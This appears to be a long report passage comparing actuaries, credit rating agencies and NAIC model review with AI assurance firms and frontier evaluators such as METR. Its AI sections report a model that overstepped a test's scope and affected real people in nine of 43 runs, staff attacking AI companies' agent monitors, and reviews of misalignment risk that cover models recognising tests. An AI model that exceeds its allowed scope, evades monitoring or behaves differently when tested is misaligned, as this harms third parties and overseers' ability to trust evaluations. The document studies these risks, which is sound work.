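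The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see what the team usually finds or how many errors it misses. The article *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge* describes what reviewers ask, including whether an insurer has deliberately used a permitted variable as a proxy for a forbidden one, such as race. In the article, Dorothy Andrews, a data scientist and actuary on the NAIC team in 2022, recalls that when she built models for an insurer, the legal department approved every variable. She sometimes gets the impression that other companies skip this step. But the NAIC's staff do not run separate tests for correlation with unlawful characteristics or for unequal effects on different groups.

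States can use the service for free and share its reports in a database, so one review of a pricing model that an insurer uses in many states can help regulators across the country. Sharing reports would help much less with AI-written arguments if each one concerned a different borrower or patient, although reviewers could still share the kinds of mistakes they had found in a particular system.

The division of labour also has a disadvantage. The experts who understand a model have no power over it, and the officials with that power may not have a modelling expert of their own. Some states that do have one sign up for the service partly in case their own modelling expert resigns.

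### A tool for examining insurers' AI

The NAIC has also developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a broader set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The tool is meant to help insurers explain how they govern AI and to help regulators understand where insurers use it.

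Regulators do not have to use the AI evaluation tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). Pilot states were trying it in examinations of insurers' finances, in examinations of how insurers treat customers, and in more general inquiries, according to a June update from NAIC (2026). The working group kept the tool's questions broad so that it could learn from the pilot which ones to drop (NAIC, 2026, February minutes).

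The timetable called for surveying companies until 30 September and releasing a revised version of the tool for public comment that month. By August the NAIC had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the software vendor Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026). The states' authority was also in dispute. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 for a single national framework on AI, but that Iowa's insurance commissioner maintained that the states' work was consistent with federal law.

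An examiner can learn from questions about governance that an insurer uses AI to draft its reasons for refusing claims. The examiner would still have to read some of those refusals, along with the claim files, to judge whether the reasons were good.

### What a signature is worth

A named signatory makes it harder for people to blame the system or each other. But Ranson was personally responsible for Equitable's valuation for years, and this did not protect its customers. A signature is much more useful if an independent expert can examine the work behind it and other members of the profession are free to criticise that work. US actuaries must report colleagues' serious violations that remain unresolved, the opposite of the old British rule. This duty came up in 31 of the 114 requests for guidance in 2025, which suggests that at least some actuaries take it seriously.

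Deep knowledge of a subject is also valuable. Soundy understood how the guarantees worked and saw the danger well before the public controversy. But specialization can make a profession narrow. Morris found British actuaries too insular and slow to learn from economists and statisticians, and Equitable's actuaries should have given more weight to the lawyers' doubts. An AI memo can combine accounting, contract law and market forecasts in a few pages, so an auditor trained in one field would often need help from another.

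The long training is a bigger problem for a new profession. If it copied the American route exactly, its first associates might not qualify until the 2030s, and by then the systems they had trained on would be long out of use. A bank could adopt some of the actuaries' rules much sooner. For instance, it could require a named person to take responsibility for every unstated assumption in a memo, and have new reviewers work under an experienced one before signing anything alone.

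American actuaries still largely write their own standards and discipline their own members. This means the rules are written by people who understand the work, but Britain had a similar arrangement before the Equitable Life crisis and found that the profession needed outside oversight. AI reasoning auditors would have an even weaker case for regulating themselves, because they would start without a record of catching errors.

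## Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies sell opinions on whether borrowers will repay, which is also the question behind the warehouse memo. They grade debt from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative grades. The agencies are private companies, but regulators gave their opinions official force. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US federal rules let some financial institutions buy only *investment grade* securities (roughly BBB or better), according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Under a rule the NAIC adopted in 2004, insurers don't have to submit a bond to the NAIC's own analysts if a registered agency already rates it, because the agency's grade converts into the official one.

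The agencies then failed on a large scale. In July 2007 the two biggest, S&P and Moody's, began mass downgrades of securities backed by risky mortgages, and S&P alone downgraded more than 1,000 by the end of the month. Write-downs on the more complex products at the centre of the crisis came to about $420 billion, out of $641 billion issued.

### How an agency rated a structured product

Those products were *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). A CDO borrows from investors to buy loans or bonds, and its own debt comes in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be much safer than the loans or bonds behind it.

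*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how agencies rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The investment bank arranging the deal sent an outline to a business manager at the agency, who passed it to an analytical manager. If the agency took the job, an analyst estimated how much the pool of assets might lose, often before the bank had finished assembling it. A committee then decided the ratings. Many deals could not go ahead without specific ratings from certain agencies.

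The analyst used a model to find a loss rate so high that the pool would exceed it only with some very small probability, D:

Pr(loss rate > scenario default rate) = D

Each grade had its own D, and AAA had the smallest. A tranche received a grade if it could withstand losses up to that grade's scenario default rate.

Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and borrowers who default repay nothing. The agency allows a AAA tranche at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of loss. If defaults are independent, the chance of more than 13 defaults is below that limit, so 87% of the pool can be AAA. Now suppose a recession has a 10% chance of happening, and each loan has a 32% chance of default in a recession and 2% otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the analyst must allow for 43 defaults, and the AAA tranche shrinks to 57%. The analyst had to assume how strongly defaults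 would cluster in this way.

The bank could discuss such assumptions with the agency. If they disagreed, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The agencies also gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank could adjust a deal until it only just passed. An AI developer who could run an auditor's checking program in private could likewise rewrite a loan memo until the program flagged no problems, without making the loan any safer.

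### Payment by the issuer

Under the issuer-pays model, the party that wants a high grade pays the agency that assigns it. SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* explains that this conflict of interest was particularly strong for mortgage products because the banks that arranged the deals influenced the choice of agency and could take their next deal to another one.

Issuers can also seek opinions from several agencies and use the most favourable, a practice called *rating shopping*. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies judge the same deal, and each is equally likely to be right, one notch too high or one notch too low, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. If the issuer uses the highest of the three ratings, the published grade is too high in 19 cases out of 27, or about 70%, and the average error is two-thirds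 of a notch upward. A bank that ran several AI reviewers on the warehouse memo and kept only the best report would introduce the same upward bias.

Ratings shopping cannot explain all inflated ratings, since more than 80% of CDO tranches were rated by two or three agencies. An agency could also lower its standards for fear of losing business. In May 2006, an S&P employee passed on a warning in an internal email that the agency's ratings might be five notches below Moody's equivalents and kill its residential mortgage business. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published the email in its exhibits.

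### What examiners found in 2008

In July 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that its examiners had found shortcomings at S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC finds credit rating conflicts and shortcomings* (2008). The examiners had checked whether the agencies followed their published methods and managed their conflicts of interest. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating the products under review. Analysts also did not always record why a rating departed from the model, and without that record nobody could later tell whether the departure was a sound judgement or a favour to a client.

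The agencies were also understaffed. Two had not expanded their CDO teams in line with the number of deals, even as the deals became more complex, and internal documents showed that two had issued some ratings before resolving questions from the analysis (*SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*). JPMorgan's reviewers had similarly approved the VaR model before anyone fixed the spreadsheets.

One analyst complained that the model missed half of a deal's risk, but added, in a line that became famous, that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But Griffin and Tang point out that the examiners went through over two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Such messages show that some analysts had doubts, but not how many ratings were wrong.

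### How far ratings departed from the models

Griffin and Tang measured the problem directly, using one major agency's data on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. For each deal, they compared the share that the agency's model would have graded AAA with the share the agency graded AAA.

The actual AAA share was larger than the model allowed in 84% of deals, and 12.1 percentage points larger on average. For the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the model allowed 42.6% to be AAA and the agency added 26.8 points. For a $500 million CDO, this means $347 million of AAA debt instead of $213 million. Deals that did best in the model got almost no adjustment.

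Griffin and Tang found that the good reasons an agency might have to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the adjustments. They also found that deals with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades later. The correlation between the model's AAA shares and the final ones was 0.49, so the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the final shares.

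The agency also broke its own limits on default risk. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met its AAA standard, and more than nine in ten met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average if the agency had made no adjustments and applied the proper standard. These results cover only one agency, but they are much better evidence than the emails because they include ordinary deals that nobody complained about.

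Models can also contain programming mistakes. Griffin and Tang mention that in 2008 the Financial Times uncovered a coding error in Moody's model for *constant-proportion debt obligations*, a highly leveraged type of CDO. S&P then admitted, in limited terms, to a computer error in five such deals. Leverage magnifies these mistakes. If a product holds positions worth ten times its capital, underestimating losses on them by 1% of their value misses losses equal to 10% of the capital. A second team that wrote its own version of the model from the same description might have caught the error, much as checking a Lean proof with independent kernels guards against bugs.

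### What reform added

The SEC began registering rating agencies in 2007, under a 2006 law. An agency can publish ratings without registering, but only a registered one counts as a *nationally recognised statistical rating organisation*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened oversight and required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations.

SEC staff now examine every registered agency at least once a year. They check whether it follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest, and how well its internal controls and compliance officer work, among other things. Some of the rules address specific failures from before the crisis:

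- Sales and marketing staff may not take part in rating decisions.
- Analysts may not help to rate a borrower whose securities they own.
- The agency's board has to approve its rating methods.
- If the rating of a security backed by a pool of assets differs materially from the result of an important model, the agency must record why.
- If the agency finds a significant error in a method that could change current ratings, it must promptly say so on its website.

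The EU also registers and supervises agencies through the European Securities and Markets Authority. Regulators share information about the largest agencies through groups called supervisory colleges. The European authority chairs the one for Fitch, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority chairs the one for Moody's.

American law still bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so its staff do not assess whether either is any good, which is the most important question. They can object that an analyst failed to write down a reason for overriding the model, but not that the reason was poor. SEC staff therefore stress in their report on the agencies (SEC, 2025) that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves, although many users buy ratings because they cannot do this.

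### The analysts and their mistakes

The ten registered agencies reported employing 5,460 credit analysts, including supervisors, in their early 2024 filings, about 7% fewer than a year earlier. S&P, Moody's and Fitch employed 4,413 of them, or 81%. The agencies had far more analysts than a new profession of AI reasoning auditors could expect to start with, yet examiners found apparent rule breaches at eight of the ten in the 2024 examinations.

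Some of these concerned conflicts of interest. An analyst at one of the three large agencies voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported this itself and fired the analyst. At a small agency, a senior employee who helped sell ratings talked with an analyst about the need to change many of them, and a committee soon met at short notice to do so. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. Another small agency measured analysts' performance in a way that SEC staff believed rewarded speed without regard to quality. It has since dropped the system.

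Two agencies did not record why a rating differed from the model's output, a fault examiners had also found in 2008. The rules require agencies to announce significant errors in their methods, but one large agency's procedures did not ensure that it would announce every kind of significant error.

For about five years, a medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods when rating one entity. Several committees considered the rating during that time, but nobody noticed the omission until the chair of a 2023 committee did. Adding reviewers does little if they all start from the same incomplete file, so the agency now has a senior analyst confirm that the committee's materials are complete. In 2022, SEC staff found that a small agency did not appear to gather and analyse all the important facts before rating, and two years later it still had not fixed this.

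Such problems have persisted for years. Carrier Management (2013) reported that an earlier round of examinations found one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported that SEC staff found a large agency handled so many deals that it had not properly reviewed the terms of every one. Annual examinations lead agencies to correct individual faults, but they have not made agencies follow their own procedures reliably.

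### Private ratings of insurers' investments

A *private rating* goes only to the issuer or selected investors. US insurers use these ratings for loans that do not trade publicly, and the ratings have become critical in calculating how much capital an insurer must hold, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of private ratings.

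In this market, the investor may want a high grade as much as the borrower does. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer must hold $4 million of capital against a $100 million loan rated BB, but only $1.5 million if the loan is rated BBB. Raising the rating by those three notches frees $2.5 million for the insurer, while its policyholders bear more risk. Making investors rather than issuers pay for ratings would do little to remove this conflict.

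Insurers' privately rated investments totalled about $350 billion at the end of 2023. Analysts at the NAIC had also graded some of these investments. According to the NAIC's original report, smaller agencies such as KBRA tended to rate them about three notches higher than the analysts did, and larger ones such as Fitch about two notches higher. Fitch and KBRA then quarrelled publicly, and KBRA accused Fitch of compromising its integrity and analytical rigour to gain market share.

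The gaps don't show which ratings are right, and the NAIC's analysts could have been too strict. The sizes of the gaps also can't be compared directly unless the agencies rated similar loans. But others have reached similar conclusions. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that private ratings held by US insurers may be systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). A newer study also found that ratings understate the risk of private credit (The Royal Gazette, 2026, *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*).

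KBRA replies that the same analysts use the same methods for its private and public ratings. In a July 2025 release, it also reported a lifetime stability ratio of 97.7% for its private ratings of structured products, compared with 96% for public ones. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a rating that starts too high can stay unchanged until the borrower defaults.

Workload is another concern. Egan-Jones, a small agency, said it rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). That is at least 150 deals per analyst, or about three a week, on top of monitoring older ratings. Excluding government debt, it had about 710 outstanding ratings per analyst at the end of 2023, while the other nine agencies averaged under 90. The comparison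 is rough because some of the other agencies' analysts work only on government debt, which Egan-Jones is not registered to rate.

In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). In August the SEC declined to let the company rate government debt and asset-backed securities. Bermuda's regulator had already removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognised providers. Egan-Jones says that it has the resources it needs and that the SEC's decision did not affect its existing registrations.

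The SEC also refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule against rating any client that provides 10% or more of an agency's annual revenue. A client had requested an unusually large number of ratings the previous November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). The same rule would be hard for a young profession to follow. An AI audit firm with five clients that pay equal fees gets 20% of its revenue from each, so it could not audit any of them.

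The NAIC has started to reduce what it calls "blind reliance" on the agencies. In August 2024 it adopted a process that lets its analysts challenge a rating that does not seem a reasonable assessment of risk and replace it with their own. The SEC does not have this power over ratings.

### Why the ratings were wrong

Conflict of interest best explains why the errors before 2008 mostly made AAA tranches too large. Analysts who were merely unskilled should have made some tranches too large and others too small, but Griffin and Tang found that 84% of the adjustments were upward. Shared optimism about house prices could also have raised ratings without any influence from fees. But it does not so easily explain why the deals that did worst in the model got the largest adjustments, which left very different deals with AAA tranches of similar size.

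If a bank pays for an audit of its own AI-written memos, the auditor has a similar reason to be lenient. Experiments in other fields have found that changing who pays can make auditors stricter, but the new payer must not also gain from a favourable result, the way insurers gain from high ratings.

Weak technical skill seems less important. Griffin and Tang's simple simulation produced results close to those of the agency's model, with a correlation of 0.82. The model's direct results were also more accurate than the final ratings, so the agency had a usable model and overrode it. More training in statistics would not have solved this, although more analysts would have had more time to settle open questions. In AI reasoning audits, it would help if auditors recorded the result of each standard test and the reason for any departure from it. Someone could then check, as Griffin and Tang did,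 whether the departures mostly favour the client.

Even an independent and skilled analyst would have lacked the data to rate these deals reliably. Senate investigators found that the agencies had little information on how the new high-risk mortgages performed, especially when house prices stagnated or fell. In the earlier example, the choice between 57% and 87% depends on what happens to borrowers in a recession, and an analyst cannot learn that from a few good years of records. An honest analyst could have shown both figures or refused to rate the deal, but the bank needed one grade and could seek it from another agency. An auditor of the warehouse memo would need to be paid even after reporting that the evidence in the file is not enough to determine whether the supermarket will stay.

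All these errors did more damage because regulations relied on ratings. Investors who needed a AAA label to satisfy a rule had less reason to ask whether a security deserved it, which encouraged banks to produce securities that barely qualified. A law that required banks to have their AI reasoning audited but did not test the auditors could similarly lead banks to seek the cheapest audit that satisfied it. Regulators could have their own staff repeat a random sample of audits, as the NAIC's analysts in effect did with private ratings, and publish how often the results differ.

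## AI assurance firms and frontier evaluators

Several kinds of organisation already check AI systems. Accounting and consulting firms usually look at governance, such as who approved a system and whether staff followed company policy. Cybersecurity assessors search for ways to break into a system or misuse it. Specialist audit firms test for bias and errors, and software vendors sell tools that list a company's AI systems and score their risks. Nonprofit evaluators and government institutes mainly test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

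BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers a fairly typical commercial service. According to the UK government's assurance roadmap, it examines an AI system's algorithms, models and data to confirm that the system performs as intended. BSI follows published technical standards, including one for measuring bias, to test different systems consistently. The company that wants the test normally pays for it. BSI might discover that a bank's memo-writing system treats similar companies differently depending on where they are, but this kind of test would not reveal that the warehouse memo left out the supermarket contract.

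The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute can get access that ordinary customers can't. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards in the company's general release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute gave the model a working internet connection and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests.

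The figure of nine in 43 describes what the model did. To learn why, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of all nine runs, and the institute published its own investigation at the same time. This work is closer to auditing reasoning than counting outcomes is, although Levy's participants did little better than chance at a similar task.

### How many people do this work

The best public estimate of the workforce comes from the UK government's roadmap, which puts the country's AI assurance market at 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, with £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it.) That is about 24 workers per company and £81,000 of value added per worker.

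This is more than twice the number of credit analysts at all ten US-registered rating agencies, but the British total covers a much looser category. The roadmap counts a company's checks on its own AI as assurance, and the market includes tools as well as services. Firms that check other companies' systems are a relatively small part of that market. An earlier government analysis, from November 2024, found only 161 assurance firms based in the UK.

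The roadmap draws on an economic analysis by the government's technology department but does not explain how the analysts found the companies or decided which of their employees to count. Depending on that choice, a large consultancy with a few AI specialists could add a handful of people to the total or several hundred. The figure of 12,500 is therefore best read as a generous upper limit on the number of independent assurers in Britain in 2024, and it is almost no help in estimating how many of them ever judge an argument.

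The government thinks the AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to using AI. If value added per worker stayed the same, that would take about 230,000 workers. Firms already struggle to recruit people with the right mix of skills, including machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards. Nobody has settled what that mix should be, and the government wants a consortium to work it out as a step towards a profession. The government's list of skills is open-ended, but it doesn't include knowledge of lending or medicine, or practice in finding flaws in other people's arguments.

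Software could reduce the need for people, but buyers can't assume it is good. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

### A nonprofit inside the AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has probably come closest to auditing long arguments. It separated from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. METR's *Updates* lists tests of new models before release, investigations of incidents, and attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their agents. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Another employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI over three weeks.

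METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do not have to buy its reviews the way banks bought credit ratings, but they have given METR access to models and *tokens*, the units they use to measure model usage. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both.

METR's access to AI companies has grown quickly. Its first review of a risk report from Anthropic, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was based on unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's evaluators could use internal models and read raw reasoning text. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an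 employee's. The team's six members received company hardware and desks and can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, hold no equity in Anthropic, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

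SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would bar METR from reviewing Anthropic.

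People learn this work inside AI companies, which is part of the difficulty. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. Someone with that background would know where to look for problems in Anthropic's safety arguments, but would also be judging the work of former colleagues. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend would avoid this conflict, at least for a while, but would also keep scarce experts away from the company they understand best.

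The complaint about authority is harder to answer. By the standards of the American bank guidance, METR has the competence for effective challenge, and its published criticisms suggest a good deal of independence, but it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

### The argument METR reviewed

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. One part concerns *misalignment*, which here means that a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend and that could lead to serious harm. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

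The rating depends on eight claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, can be expected to do little harm.
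- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
- Anthropic has considered the threats that matter.
- The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

An auditor can learn a lot from how such claims fit together, even before looking at the evidence. Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. It concludes from two of these that hidden misalignment is "unlikely", from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

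The strength of the combined evidence depends on how independent the four lines are. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds of misalignment and each line of evidence divides those odds by three. If the four lines are independent, together they divide the odds by 81, and the probability of misalignment falls from 50% to about 1%. If all four share the same weakness, they may be worth little more than one line, which would leave the probability near 25%. Anthropic lists a possible shared weakness among the limitations of its argument, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would undermine the tests of the new models and probably part of the experience with earlier ones.

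### The same conclusion on different grounds

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

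This disagreement has practical consequences, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk is the probability that an AI model is dangerously misaligned, times the probability that it could cause a catastrophe, times the probability that safeguards fail.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
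| Reviewer | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

The developer and the reviewer agree exactly about today's model. If the next model is certain to be capable enough, the developer's estimate doubles and the reviewer's rises a hundredfold. An audit that only reported agreement with the conclusion would hide this difference. The warehouse memo could have the same problem. If the credit committee approved the loan because of its collateral while the memo's author was relying on the company's cash, they would disagree once warehouse prices fell.

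Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that the assessment methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is a criticism of the inference, because Anthropic could have found roughly the same evidence in a more dangerous world. JPMorgan's short back-test had a similar weakness, since it would often have looked normal even if the VaR had been half its correct value.

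METR described this review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on the internal version of the risk report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful outsider with only the public text would therefore probably have been too optimistic.

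No version of the report could have revealed facts that Anthropic did not know. According to ai.rud.is, the report disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had a gap for eleven months before anyone at the company noticed. Anthropic then raised its rating of an earlier risk from chemical and biological misuse. A reviewer who has only the document must rely on Anthropic's account of such safeguards, whereas the three-week attacks on monitoring systems test them directly.

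Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but removed nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its methodology, without changing any of its conclusions.

### Finding fault with a conclusion one accepts

Five months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed another argument from Anthropic, that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

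Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the risk, well before it could do all of that research itself.

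Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a researcher. Fifteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If the 15 were a random sample, there would be a 5% chance that all of them said no even if 18% of all employees thought the answer was yes. Counting the blank as a no lowers the 18% to 17%, so in this invented example the miscount matters much less than the small sample. A leading question would be worse still, because asking more people would not correct it.

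This is the clearest example of auditing reasoning among the work described here. METR checked a premise against the survey answers, asked whether the survey could support the conclusion, and found an omission. It also noticed bad reasons for an acceptable conclusion, which readers in Park's experiment and the programmers in *FindTheFlaws* found difficult. METR's reviewers had several advantages over those participants, including non-public materials and previous work on similar surveys. In another review of an Anthropic report that spring, METR (2026) judged whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous separately from the points on which it disagreed. A format like that may help, because reviewers then have to assess the argument even if they believe the conclusion.

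These cases don't provide a detection rate. METR found a miscounted answer, but nobody knows how many errors it missed. Anthropic could estimate the rate by planting a few false premises in a draft and telling only a third party what they were.

### More access and less to show

In November METR published two more reviews based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's evaluators had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data.

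However, readers can check less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that it wouldn't help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

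Outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment because they lack its access. Auditors of banks and hospitals would face the same trade-off between access and repeatability. A second auditor with equal access could show whether the interpretation depended on who made it. Access also makes auditors a target for theft. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

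### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors had to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

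In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. By their description, METR's October review belongs near the bottom of the scale because it relied on a document the company wrote. The November assessment had some features of AAL-2 but covered only one kind of risk.

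An auditor checking the warehouse memo at the lowest level would accept the loan file as the bank supplied it. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out that somebody had removed the supermarket contract from the file before the audit began.

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only public information and products, so the assessors may not know under what conditions a company ran its tests or whether it left out bad results. Companies that give more access usually negotiate private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Results can also become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. The paper therefore recommends that each audit state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. An audit of a loan memo could likewise lapse if the borrower lost a major customer.

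Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit if demand for audits grows. The gaps they describe are still worth taking seriously, and METR's veto and redaction terms illustrate them well.

The levels mostly measure access and trust, but a company can be honest and still argue badly. Equitable Life's actuaries, for example, had all the figures for their £1.5 billion problem. A good scale for reasoning audits would also have to measure how many errors the auditors usually find.

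### Reviews by AI agents

If qualified people are scarce, AI could do some of the auditing. *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the firm had begun to offer external quality assessments by a team of mainly AI agents. Such an assessment is normally an outside review of whether a company's internal auditors follow their profession's standards, and it consists largely of comparing files with a list of requirements. The announcement is not evidence that the agents do this work well.

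Park's experiment gives a rough idea of how much time AI agents might save in checking arguments. Given a list of possible error types, AI reviewers found 79% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound texts. Suppose they did equally well on the 4,000 memos in the earlier bank example, and 400 of those had a hidden omission. They would flag 316 flawed memos and 720 sound ones. If a person spent two hours on each flagged memo and always judged it correctly, the bank would need about 2,100 hours of human review, instead of the 16,000 needed to spend four hours on every memo. But no person would look at the 84 flawed memos that the AI reviewers missed.

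The bank could use some of the hours it saved to read a random sample of the memos that passed, in case the agents and the system that wrote the memos keep missing the same kind of omission.

Anthropic's August report contains an unusual example of AI review, a section in which Claude assesses the company's case that its models pose little risk from misalignment. Claude can read all 186 pages in moments and has the technical knowledge to assess them, but it belongs to the same family of models whose risk is in question. Its objections could still be useful, because Anthropic's staff or METR could check them. Its approval is worth much less, because a misaligned model would also have a strong incentive to approve.

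## Certificates and accreditation for AI auditors

A bank that wants an outside firm to check its AI usually can't tell a careful firm from a careless one. Many industries deal with this problem through a chain of checks, and one now exists for AI. An organisation follows a published standard, a certifier confirms that it does, and a national accreditation body checks the certifier.

### One company's certificate

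Accelleo is a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector. In May 2026 the certifier BSI audited and certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026). The standard dates from December 2023 and sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI responsibly. At the bank with the warehouse memo, such a system might include a list of approved AI tools, a record of their risks and a rule that a loan officer must read every memo.

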